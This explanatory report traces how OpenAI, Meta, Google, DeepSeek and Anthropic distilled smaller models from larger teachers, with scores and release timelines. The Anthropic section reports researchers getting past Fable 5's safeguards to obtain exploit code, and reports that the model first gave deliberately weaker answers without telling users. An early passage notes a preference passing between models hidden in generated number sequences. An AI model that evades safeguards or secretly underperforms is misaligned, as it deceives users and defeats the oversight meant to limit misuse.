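Some evidence suggests that OpenAI reused old bases. Pokrass said in the Latent Space interview that the full-sized GPT-4.1 was a new "mid-train" (a further round of training on selected material, between pretraining and the later stages), and that only the two smaller versions, mini and nano, had new pretraining. She did not name the older base, but an experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggests that it was GPT-4o's. Researchers gave one model a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained the other model on those numbers. The preference passed between the two models in both directions, which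 in other cases seems to require that both models began training from the same parameters.

| Model | Base | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | GPT-4o | Kourabi and Patel, without a source |
| GPT-4.5 | New and larger | OpenAI's announcement |
| GPT-4.1 | An older base, probably GPT-4o's, with new mid-training | OpenAI staff, supported by an outside experiment |
| GPT-4.1 mini and nano | New and small | OpenAI staff |
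| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Kourabi and Patel, without a source |

The evidence is weakest for GPT-5. The fifteen months between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 were long enough to pretrain another model of similar size, and outsiders could not easily distinguish such a model from GPT-4o by price or speed. Mid-training also makes it less clear what "the same base" means. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI feeds data from its products back into mid-training, so a model could share GPT-4o's pretraining and still have learned a great deal since.

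If they are right, OpenAI's progress in this period provides almost no evidence on whether larger pretraining runs still bring gains, because the company's main models weren't built on such runs. GPT-4.5, the one model it released from a larger run, had no reasoning training.

### Better models without the capacity to offer them

In August 2025, the month GPT-5 launched, Altman said that OpenAI had better models than the ones it offered but lacked the capacity to serve them. He had told Reddit users in autumn 2024, in answers quoted in the Bloomberg article, that OpenAI faced "a lot of limitations and hard decisions" about how to use its compute. A shortage of chips later delayed the launch of GPT-4.5 for most subscribers.

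Altman made the remark on the record and was in a position to know, so it is good evidence of a capability gap in August 2025. It also suited OpenAI, which was raising money to build data centres. He gave no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown, and he did not say that the better models were larger. A model can be too expensive to offer because it has many parameters or because it writes very long chains of reasoning, and chips are scarce in either case.

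In July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kourabi and Patel write that it was a version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a programming model that OpenAI released later that year. If it also used the GPT-4o base, as their account implies, OpenAI had an internal model that summer that was stronger at mathematics than anything it sold but probably no larger.

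### Base models in 2026

Kourabi and Patel also wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had "now fixed their pretraining problems" and would improve faster as a result. They did not say what the problems were or which model benefited. Together with Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6, this gives some reason to expect that OpenAI returned to larger pretraining runs during 2026. But both predate the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so neither shows what those models were built on.

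GPT-6 Astra could have used several times GPT-4.5's compute and still have fallen short of the old trend. You's estimate in Transformer was that nobody would complete a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times GPT-4's scale, before 2027. Test scores can't show whether GPT-6 Astra had a larger base model, because according to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI had already made 18 months of progress without one. Better evidence would be a statement from OpenAI about the model's pretraining, or a large improvement in recalling obscure facts without searching for them, which is where GPT-4.5's size had helped most.

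## Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025

On 5 April 2025, Meta announced three Llama 4 models and let anyone download the two smaller ones, Scout and Maverick. It described the third, Behemoth, as their teacher and said it was still in training, but never released it. Claims that Claude 3.5 Opus was a teacher rest on unnamed sources, whereas Meta itself published Behemoth's size and explained how it had used the model.

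### Size and training

Llama 4 was Meta's first family of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their blocks of parameters, called experts. The sizes in the table come from Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The token counts and chip hours for Scout and Maverick come from Meta's documentation, as collected in *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation with almost the same title.

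| | Scout | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion |
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion | nearly 2 trillion |
| Training tokens | about 40 trillion | about 22 trillion | more than 30 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 2,400 | 1,300 | 100 |
| Chip hours for pretraining | 5.0 million | 2.4 million | not stated |

Behemoth's token count is the least certain figure here. Meta gave it for the "overall data mixture" right after describing Behemoth's training run, so it probably applies to that run. *The Llama 4 Herd* reads it this way and warns against confusing it with the counts for the two smaller models.

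At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, Behemoth's pretraining would have taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 23 times as much as Maverick's. Meta used about 32,000 chips for it and reported a speed of 390 trillion operations a second on each. At that speed, the run would have lasted about 48 days and used 37 million chip hours, five times as many as Meta reported for Scout and Maverick together. If Behemoth taught both smaller models, their published hours therefore leave out most of the computing used to produce them.

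Meta heavily overtrained the two smaller models, Maverick and Scout, but not Behemoth. At eight bits per parameter, Behemoth would fill four servers of eight H100 chips each, while Maverick fits on one such server. Scout fits on a single H100 at four bits per parameter.

### How Behemoth taught Maverick

Meta trained Maverick by codistillation, using probabilities that Behemoth produced during its own pretraining. As in ordinary distillation, the loss combined the student's error on the true next token with its mismatch with the teacher's probabilities, and λ is the weight on the mismatch. λ is usually fixed, but Meta changed the weighting during training. A higher λ pulls the student's predictions closer to the teacher's. Suppose the next word in the text is "cup", and Behemoth gave "cup" a probability of 0.6, "mug" 0.3 and all other words a total of 0.1. With λ at 0.8, the loss is lowest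 when the student gives "cup" 0.68 and "mug" 0.24. With λ at 0.2, it is lowest at 0.92 and 0.06.

Meta did not say in the announcement whether the weight λ rose or fell, or whether it depended on the stage of training, the kind of text or the teacher's confidence. A teacher that is still in pretraining makes poor predictions at first, which favours raising λ over time. But a teacher's predictions are often vague about the rare facts that plain text supplies, which favours lowering it. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news summary of the launch, lists the distillation details as undisclosed.

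The second part of the recipe reduced the compute needed for distillation. Behemoth needs about 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP to run a forward pass on one token, more than five times what it takes to train Maverick on that token, so running Behemoth separately over all 22 trillion of Maverick's tokens would have taken far more compute than training Maverick. Meta avoided most of this by reusing the predictions from Behemoth's own pretraining as targets for most of Maverick's text. It ran Behemoth again only for new data added to Maverick's training mixture. If a fifth of Maverick's text was new (a hypothetical share), those extra passes would have taken slightly more compute than Maverick's whole pretraining.

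The announcement also describes Behemoth's later training, including a reinforcement learning system that Meta had rebuilt for a model of this size, so Behemoth's pretraining was probably finished or nearly finished by April. Anything Behemoth learned after that would have come too late for Maverick's pretraining.

Meta reported that codistillation brought "substantial quality improvements" on its tests but gave no figures. It has not released a version of Maverick trained without Behemoth, so outsiders cannot measure how much the teacher helped.

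### Whether Scout was also a student

Accounts differ on whether Meta distilled Scout as well as Maverick from Behemoth because its own announcement is unclear. The opening summary introduces Scout and Maverick and credits the quality of "these models" to distillation from Behemoth, but the technical passage names only Maverick as codistilled. Willison (2025) wrote on launch day, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, that Meta had used Behemoth to train both. In July, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) also named both in the SemiAnalysis article *Meta Superintelligence*.

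Willison was describing Meta's post, so his account is not separate evidence. SemiAnalysis may have had its own sources but cited none on this point. The token counts give a small reason to doubt that Scout was a student of Behemoth. Scout trained on about 40 trillion tokens. If Behemoth's mixture was not much above 30 trillion, Behemoth had no predictions already computed for a good part of Scout's text, unless Scout trained on some passages more than once. Maverick was certainly a student of Behemoth. Scout probably was too, at least in part, because Meta's general statement covers it, but how Meta used Behemoth to teach it is unknown.

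### Early claims and reception

Meta wrote that Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. R&D World quoted a bolder claim that Behemoth, while still in training, was "already the highest-performing base model in the world."

In making these claims, Meta compared Behemoth only with models that answer without long reasoning, although reasoning models led on the same subjects at the time. On GPQA, one of the tests Meta named, the small reasoning model o3-mini had already beaten GPT-4.5 by eight points, and Behemoth's student model, Maverick, scored less than two points below GPT-4.5. Outsiders could not check Behemoth's results because they had no access to the model.

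They could check the student models. The scores below come from Meta's documentation. Llama 3.1 405B was Meta's largest earlier model, and it uses all of its parameters for every token.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 17 billion | 17 billion |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 73.4% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 57.2% | 69.8% |
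| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 27.7% | 32.8% | 43.4% |

By these figures, both students beat a model with 24 times as many active parameters. Distillation may account for part of their advantage, but better data, more training text and a new design may also have contributed.

Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, but the score came from an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, not the version people could download. Meta also advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, but had trained it on passages of at most 256,000, and early users on Reddit reported that quality began to slip at around 32,000. SemiAnalysis judged that neither student was the best model of its size. Lockwood called the whole family a failure in *Llama 4*, a set of technical notes.

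### Postponed, then dropped

Nusca (2025) notes in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta never publicly committed to a release date. The Wall Street Journal, citing people inside the company, reported that Meta first planned to release Behemoth in April, then in June, and by mid-May was aiming for autumn or later.

The Journal's sources said engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. According to Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025), staff were asking whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a public release. In *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, Crouse (2025) connected the delay with a wider suspicion, inside and outside Meta, that large models had plateaued.

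In June Meta created a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July the New York Times reported that some of the lab's leaders had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model, which outsiders cannot download. OODA Loop's *Meta's New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* reproduces the opening of the story, which cites two people who knew about the matter. The Times's sources also said Meta had finished training Behemoth, delayed its release because of weak internal results, and stopped testing it when the new lab started work.

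Meta did not dispute this in its reply, printed in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. A spokesperson said the company would keep releasing leading open models and added, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically".

In August 2025, Capital Brief relayed a further Times report that Meta would abandon Behemoth. Meta was then reorganising its AI operations for the fourth time in six months, by The Information's count. A year later, it had still not released the model. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) named Maverick as Meta's last open release before that month.

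The Journal and the Times separately reported that people at Meta found Behemoth disappointing. Neither account includes a test score, so it is unknown how far the model fell short of expectations. The plans for a closed model also gave the new leaders a reason to drop Behemoth that was unrelated to its quality.

### What may have gone wrong

In July, Patel and colleagues offered a technical explanation that is specific enough to examine, though they presented it as their own belief and gave no source for most of it.

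The first suspected cause is the way Behemoth handled long texts. In ordinary attention, each token can draw on every token before it, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. A text of 10,000 tokens involves about 50 million pairs of tokens. Cutting it into ten blocks, and letting tokens draw only on their own block, reduces that to about 5 million, but the first token in each block can then draw on nothing earlier. Behemoth used blocks in some layers and attention over the whole text in others. Patel and colleagues thought that too few layers covered the whole text for the model to reason over long stretches, and that Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem in time.

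Patel and colleagues also blamed a change in how Behemoth assigned tokens to experts. At first, each expert chose the tokens it would process. This spreads the work evenly during training, when an expert may have 128,000 tokens to choose from, but works badly when a model is writing, because each customer's text grows one token at a time. Partway through training, Meta switched to letting tokens choose their experts, and Patel and colleagues believed the result was clearly worse than a model trained that way throughout.

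Meta also switched its data during the run from public collections to text from its own web crawler, which the team struggled to clean and deduplicate. Patel and colleagues added that nobody had the authority to choose between competing research directions, so some design choices went into the model without proper testing.

Maverick could avoid some of these faults. A student copies the teacher's probabilities but not its internal design, so it need not inherit the teacher's awkward attention. But the probabilities are a worse guide where the teacher predicts badly, and Patel and colleagues thought this limited how good the students could be.

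This helps explain how Behemoth could be useful as a teacher and still fail as a product. As a teacher, it only had to improve Maverick, and Meta had already paid most of its cost. But with 17 times as many active parameters as Maverick, it was slow and expensive to run, so it was worth releasing only if it was much better than cheaper models.

The cost of running the model may have mattered less to Meta than it did to Anthropic with Claude 3.5 Opus. Meta planned to let others download Behemoth and run it at their own expense, so a release would have cost the company fairly little. Meta therefore more likely held Behemoth back because the model was poor, or because it feared further damage to its reputation after Llama 4, than because it lacked chips.

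Even if Behemoth was poor, that would not show that scaling had stopped working. To test that, an outsider would need to compare Behemoth's scores with those of a smaller model trained with the same recipe and no teacher. Meta published some scores for Behemoth at the Llama 4 launch, while it was still in training, but none for such a smaller model. If Patel and colleagues are right, Behemoth lost much of its potential to mistakes in design and data, and its size mainly made those mistakes more expensive.

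### Meta's larger models in 2026

Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company had rebuilt its pretraining over nine months and could now match Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Training methods had improved across the field in that year, but a wasteful Llama 4 recipe would also help explain so wide a gap. Meta said at the time that it was developing larger models.

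In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as distilled from "Muse" but does not specify which Muse model was the teacher. The teacher might have been a version of Muse Spark, which was already on sale, or a larger model that was not yet public. On Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, Glimmer scored 35 and Maverick 14.

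Meta unveiled one of those larger models on 12 October. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reports that Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full were previously code-named Watermelon. Meta sells access to both, but only subscribers to its programming product can use Full.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) gives some evidence on a question left open by Behemoth, which Meta shelved: whether a larger pretraining run can be worthwhile. Meta tested Muse Wonder Full and the smaller Muse Spark 1.3 on kinds of tasks it had concentrated on in later training and on kinds it had not. Wonder Full did better on the second group than Spark's pattern of scores would predict, which Meta attributes to "larger, stronger base models". This suggests that a larger run can help, but the new base is also better in other ways, so the comparison can't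 isolate the effect of size.

Meta also plans to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone who uses its Muse assistant. Muse Wonder may therefore be a teacher model, as Behemoth was, but customers can already use it. Meta's announcement doesn't mention a larger model behind it.

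## Google's Gemini and Gemma, and DeepSeek-R1

Google and DeepSeek have each released a student model together with the larger model that taught it, so outsiders can test both, which they could not do with Claude 3.5 Opus or Behemoth. Google has also explained how it distilled its Gemma models, which anyone can download, but it hasn't named the models that taught them.

### Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash

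Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Flash on 14 May 2024, when customers were already using Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the blog post announcing it, *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2024), wrote that some customers needed a faster and cheaper model than 1.5 Pro, and that Google had trained Flash by distillation from 1.5 Pro. DeepLearning.AI's summary of the launch, *Google IO developers conference reveals new AI models, features and upgrades*, gives prices of $3.50 per million input tokens for Pro and $0.35 for Flash, for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

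Google's Gemma team later published scores for both models, and for their successors, in *Gemma 3 Technical Report*.

| Test | 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.6 | 24.9 | 29.9 | 44.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.0 | 59.1 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 67.3 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH (contest problems) | 77.9 | 86.5 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
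| FACTS Grounding (keeping to a supplied document) | 82.9 | 80.0 | 84.6 | 82.8 |

Flash scored 86% to 90% as high as its teacher on science, academic knowledge and mathematics, but only about a third as high on SimpleQA. When a document supplied the facts, Flash did slightly better than Pro. One would expect these results if a student mainly loses rare facts. The scores only roughly measure the loss at launch, because they date from March 2025 and Google had updated 1.5 Pro by then. They also don't show how much Flash gained from its teacher.

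Gemini 2.0 Flash beat 1.5 Pro on all ten tests in the report, so Google's cheap model had outperformed the previous generation's teacher within a year. Hassabis's statement covers only 1.5 Flash and is not evidence of what taught 2.0 Flash.

### The missing Ultra

Gemini 1.0, launched in December 2023, came in three sizes called Ultra, Pro and Nano. In his post, Hassabis presents only Pro and Flash as 1.5 models and doesn't explain why there is no 1.5 Ultra. Google now uses the name "Ultra" for a subscription.

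The simplest explanation for why Google didn't release a Gemini 1.5 Ultra, as with Anthropic's Opus, is that it may not have beaten 1.5 Pro by enough to justify a higher running cost. *Advancing Vehicle Plate Recognition* (2024), a study that used Gemini models to read number plates, summarises Google's comparison, in which the mid-sized 1.5 Pro performed broadly as well as 1.0 Ultra.

Google may instead have trained a larger model and kept it as a teacher. At Google's developer conference, Hassabis said that Google always has many models in training and uses "our very large and powerful ones to help teach and train" its production-ready models, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Google I/O 2024* (2024). This contrast suggests that Google had teachers it did not sell. His remark makes an unreleased 1.5 Ultra plausible but doesn't show that one existed, because he was describing a general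 practice and the very large models could have included 1.0 Ultra, which Google had already launched. He also didn't say that a good Flash model would be impossible without such a teacher.

### The Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 lines

Release dates and relative costs are much better documented for these models than sizes or teachers. Google executive Koray Kavukcuoglu announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as a frontier model for programming, office work and cyber defence. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that only a small group of testers could use it at first, with a focus on cyber defence. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for everyone, including developers and consumers. Argon's release lag was at least the 13 days between the two announcements, because the model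 must have been usable inside Google before the first one.

Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, presenting it as a model with frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Neon slightly above Gemini 4 Carbon, another model in the line, on its own index of general ability, and found that Neon cost about 17% less per task. Neon's size can't be inferred from that saving, because the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model writes.

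Neon looks like a student of Argon because it is newer and Google promotes its low cost, as it did with 1.5 Flash. But the same reasoning would suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a student of Claude 3 Opus, and Amodei has denied that any larger model was involved in training Sonnet.

A model can also be released before the model that taught it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's model documentation, dates the entry for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2 September, four weeks before Google announced Argon. An unreleased version of Argon could still have taught 3.8 Flash, as Behemoth taught Maverick while Behemoth was still in training. The dates neither support this possibility nor rule it out.

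### Gemma's unnamed teachers

Google builds its open Gemma models from the same research as Gemini.

| Generation | Distilled during pretraining | Pretrained without a teacher | What Google says about the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 2 and 9 billion parameters | 27 billion | "A large model" |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | All four sizes, 1 to 27 billion | None | Not named |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |

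The second generation of Gemma is the best documented. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) presents distillation as an alternative to longer training, because the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve by 1 or 2% at most. The two student models learned only from a teacher's probabilities for the next token, with no separate loss term for the correct token.

The team measured the gain by training two 2-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each, one in the ordinary way and one with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The model trained without a teacher averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the one trained with a teacher averaged 67.7.

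A second test used students of 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Distillation lowered it by about two at every size, from 17 to 15 for the largest student. Busbridge and colleagues' formula predicts the biggest gains for the smallest students, but in their comparison small students were also trained on less text.

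The released models are weaker evidence that distillation helps. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained on a third less text than its predecessor but scored 52.2 on MMLU, compared with 42.3. The Gemma team credits distillation for the improvement, but it had also changed the model's design.

The team does not explicitly name the teacher. It says it chose a 7-billion-parameter teacher for the test to resemble "our target distillation from 27B to 9B". This suggests that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma was the teacher for the 9-billion one, in which case that teacher was public. The teacher for the smallest model remains unclear.

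In later training, a larger model wrote most of the answers used for fine-tuning, and the reward model was about ten times the size of the model it graded. If the 27-billion-parameter model was trained the same way, as the description implies, its teacher was larger than any Gemma model and its reward model had roughly 270 billion parameters. These could have been Gemini models already on sale or models that Google kept internal.

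Google distilled every size of Gemma 3, including the largest. For each token, the team sampled 256 options from a vocabulary of about 262,000, favouring those to which the teacher gave a higher probability, and trained the student on only those. Google doesn't name the teacher, but it was probably a Gemini model or a relative of one. No Gemma model had more than 27 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 uses the same vocabulary as Gemini 2.0, which makes it easy to match probabilities between them.

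The Gemma 3 team says its 27-billion-parameter model is comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma scored 89.0 on MATH against Gemini's 86.5, but 10.0 on SimpleQA against Gemini's 24.9. Testing only mathematics would suggest that the small open model had caught up with the large commercial one.

The Gemma 3 team also tested how large a teacher should be. Earlier studies had often found that small students learn better from smaller teachers. The team trained the same student with a small teacher and with a large one. The small teacher worked better for short training runs, and the large one for long runs. This agrees with Busbridge and colleagues' formula, in which more training text lets a student make use of a better teacher. Developers who overtrain their small models therefore have the most to gain from a very large teacher.

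*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) says that pretraining was "similar" to Gemma 3's but doesn't mention distillation or a teacher. Taken literally, "similar" would include distillation, but Google has dropped the method before. *T5Gemma 2* (2025), which describes models adapted from Gemma 3 to a different design, explains that the researchers stopped using distillation because loading the extra data added too much overhead. They also thought that its benefit depended heavily on the capacity of the teacher and the student.

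### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six student models for anyone to download. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they made the students by fine-tuning open models, pretrained by Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama), on 800,000 examples generated by R1. The students learned from text, so they could use different vocabularies from R1's. DeepSeek did not train them with reinforcement learning.

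| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
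| Qwen student | 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored seven to nine points lower than R1 on each of these tests. It has one twenty-first as many total parameters as R1. At eight bits per parameter, it fits on one H100 chip, while R1 is slightly too big for a server with eight. The student doesn't need much less computation per token, however, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The largest Llama student needs almost twice as much computation per token as R1 and still scores lower.

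Much of the loss is in reliability. When Guo and colleagues had each student answer every AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%. R1 reached 86.7% with majority voting, solving one more problem than the student.

The smallest student's ranking against closed models depends on the test. On AIME it scored three times as high as GPT-4o and also beat the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on that basis the DeepSeek-R1 paper describes it as better than the best closed models. On GPQA, though, it scored 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Sonnet. The comparison of students doesn't include SimpleQA, on which Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most, but anyone can run that test because all the models are public.

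### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues also checked whether a small model could do as well without the teacher. They trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps.

| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
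| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuned on R1's text | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model leads by 13 points on average. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares this gap with a similar result from the French company Mistral, whose 24-billion-parameter student averaged 60.71 when distilled and 58.91 with reinforcement learning alone, a difference of 1.8 points. The two companies used different tests and recipes, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but DeepSeek's is probably near the high end.

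DeepSeek's early experiments suggest why a large teacher can matter. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It worked once the team moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A large model could therefore discover long reasoning by trial and error, and small ones could then copy it. Size was not the only factor, since reinforcement learning did improve a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. That model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version.

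The comparison leaves out the computing used to create R1, but using an existing teacher takes very little. R1 averaged about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition problems. If its 800,000 training examples were that long, writing them took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Pretraining the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly six thousand times as much. Even if R1 wrote ten attempts for every example DeepSeek kept, generating the students' training data would have taken less than 1% as much computing as pretraining.

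DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately train R1's base model on synthetic text, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1 may therefore have had teacher models that DeepSeek didn't choose and can't list, which limits how open the company can be about R1's training.

### Time between teacher and student

Google's customers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for less than five months before Flash arrived, and DeepSeek released R1 and its students together. These intervals don't measure the release lag, which is the time between a teacher becoming usable and its release. DeepSeek had R1 for some time before the public did, because R1 first had to generate the 800,000 examples and the students then had to train on them. Neither company has said when its teacher was first usable, so the release lag is unknown even for these two teachers.

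## Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Opus 5, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but kept it off general sale because it was so good at breaking into software. Two months later the company began selling a model of similar ability to anyone, with safeguards on dangerous subjects. Anthropic had said little about why it never released Claude 3.5 Opus, but it published its reason for withholding Mythos Preview, the date its staff began using the model, and a system card (a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks) of more than 240 pages. It did not publish the model's size.

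### From internal use to general sale

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the Preview dates the start of internal use to 24 February. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The table counts days from 24 February.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
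|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of the Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Selected organisations get the Preview | 42 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale, and selected organisations get Mythos 5 | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models | 108 |
| 26 June | The US government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again | 122 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general sale | 127 |
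| 24 July | Opus 5 goes on general sale | 150 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 189 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 258 |

Restricted access to the Preview therefore came six weeks after Anthropic began using its first usable version internally. Partners received a later version, which had been ready for less time. General access to this class of models came nine weeks after restricted access, though Anthropic never put the Preview itself on general sale.

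Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are one model with the same parameters. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is available to vetted partners. Both came out on the same day, so there was no delay between restricted and general access. Anthropic reports "extensive internal use" before release in the pair's system card (Anthropic, 2026) but gives no date, so it is unknown how long the company had been using the model. Anthropic has not published a starting date for internal use of Opus 5 or the 5.1 and 5.2 models either.

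Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the early-access programme as a head start for defenders. The programme began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations. Mythos 5.2, the newest version, is still limited to vetted users, so more than seven months after the announcement Anthropic has not released an unrestricted model of this class to the public.

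General access lasted three days at first. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality at login, so it cut off all of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that older and weaker models could do the same tasks. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, according to Fortune (2026), more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 again.

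During those 19 days, the best Claude model customers could buy was Opus 4.8, as it had been before 9 June. The release lag for this class of model had ended, but the capability gap reopened, which a single release date does not show.

### Safety as a reason for delay

Anthropic said it withheld the Preview largely because of the model's skill at hacking. In the company's tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous models, did not require it to withhold the Preview. The decision was therefore a judgement by the company's leaders.

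Fable 5's safeguards are mainly classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to distil the model, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had set the classifiers broadly enough to catch many harmless requests so that it could release the model quickly.

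Another safeguard covered requests about building advanced AI. At first, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to these requests without telling users. After an outcry from developers, recounted in the AI newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic switched to visible refusals or handovers. As far as outsiders know, Fable 5 closed the size gap at Anthropic in June by giving customers access to a model as large as the company's best internal one. The capability gap remained in hacking, biology and AI development, where Anthropic had deliberately created it.

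Anthropic may have had other reasons for holding the Preview back. It was short of chips, and in June it planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then restore it when capacity allowed. If it could not serve subscribers a model priced at $50 per million output tokens, it probably lacked the capacity in April for one priced at $125. But a chip shortage alone would not explain why Anthropic did not offer the Preview to ordinary customers at any price. *Behold Mythos!* also mentions sceptics who thought the emphasis on danger was a way of advertising the model's power.

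Safety is still the best explanation for most of the nine weeks between restricted and general access. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It also accepted filters that annoyed paying customers. It is unlikely to have done all this just for publicity. The chip shortage probably had more effect on how much subscribers could use Fable 5 than on when it came out.

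### Lower prices for the same ability

Mythos 5 cost 60% less than the Preview, and Anthropic wrote that users would find it "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" the Preview in most cases. The scores below, collected by Epoch AI, are from two of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can complete a whole simulated attack, and the OSS-Fuzz figure is the share of attempts in which the model found a flaw and made the program crash.

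| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input price, per million tokens | $5 | $25 | $10 |
| Output price, per million tokens | $25 | $125 | $50 |
| CyScenarioBench | 16.6% | 29.2% | 36.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, crash or better | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |

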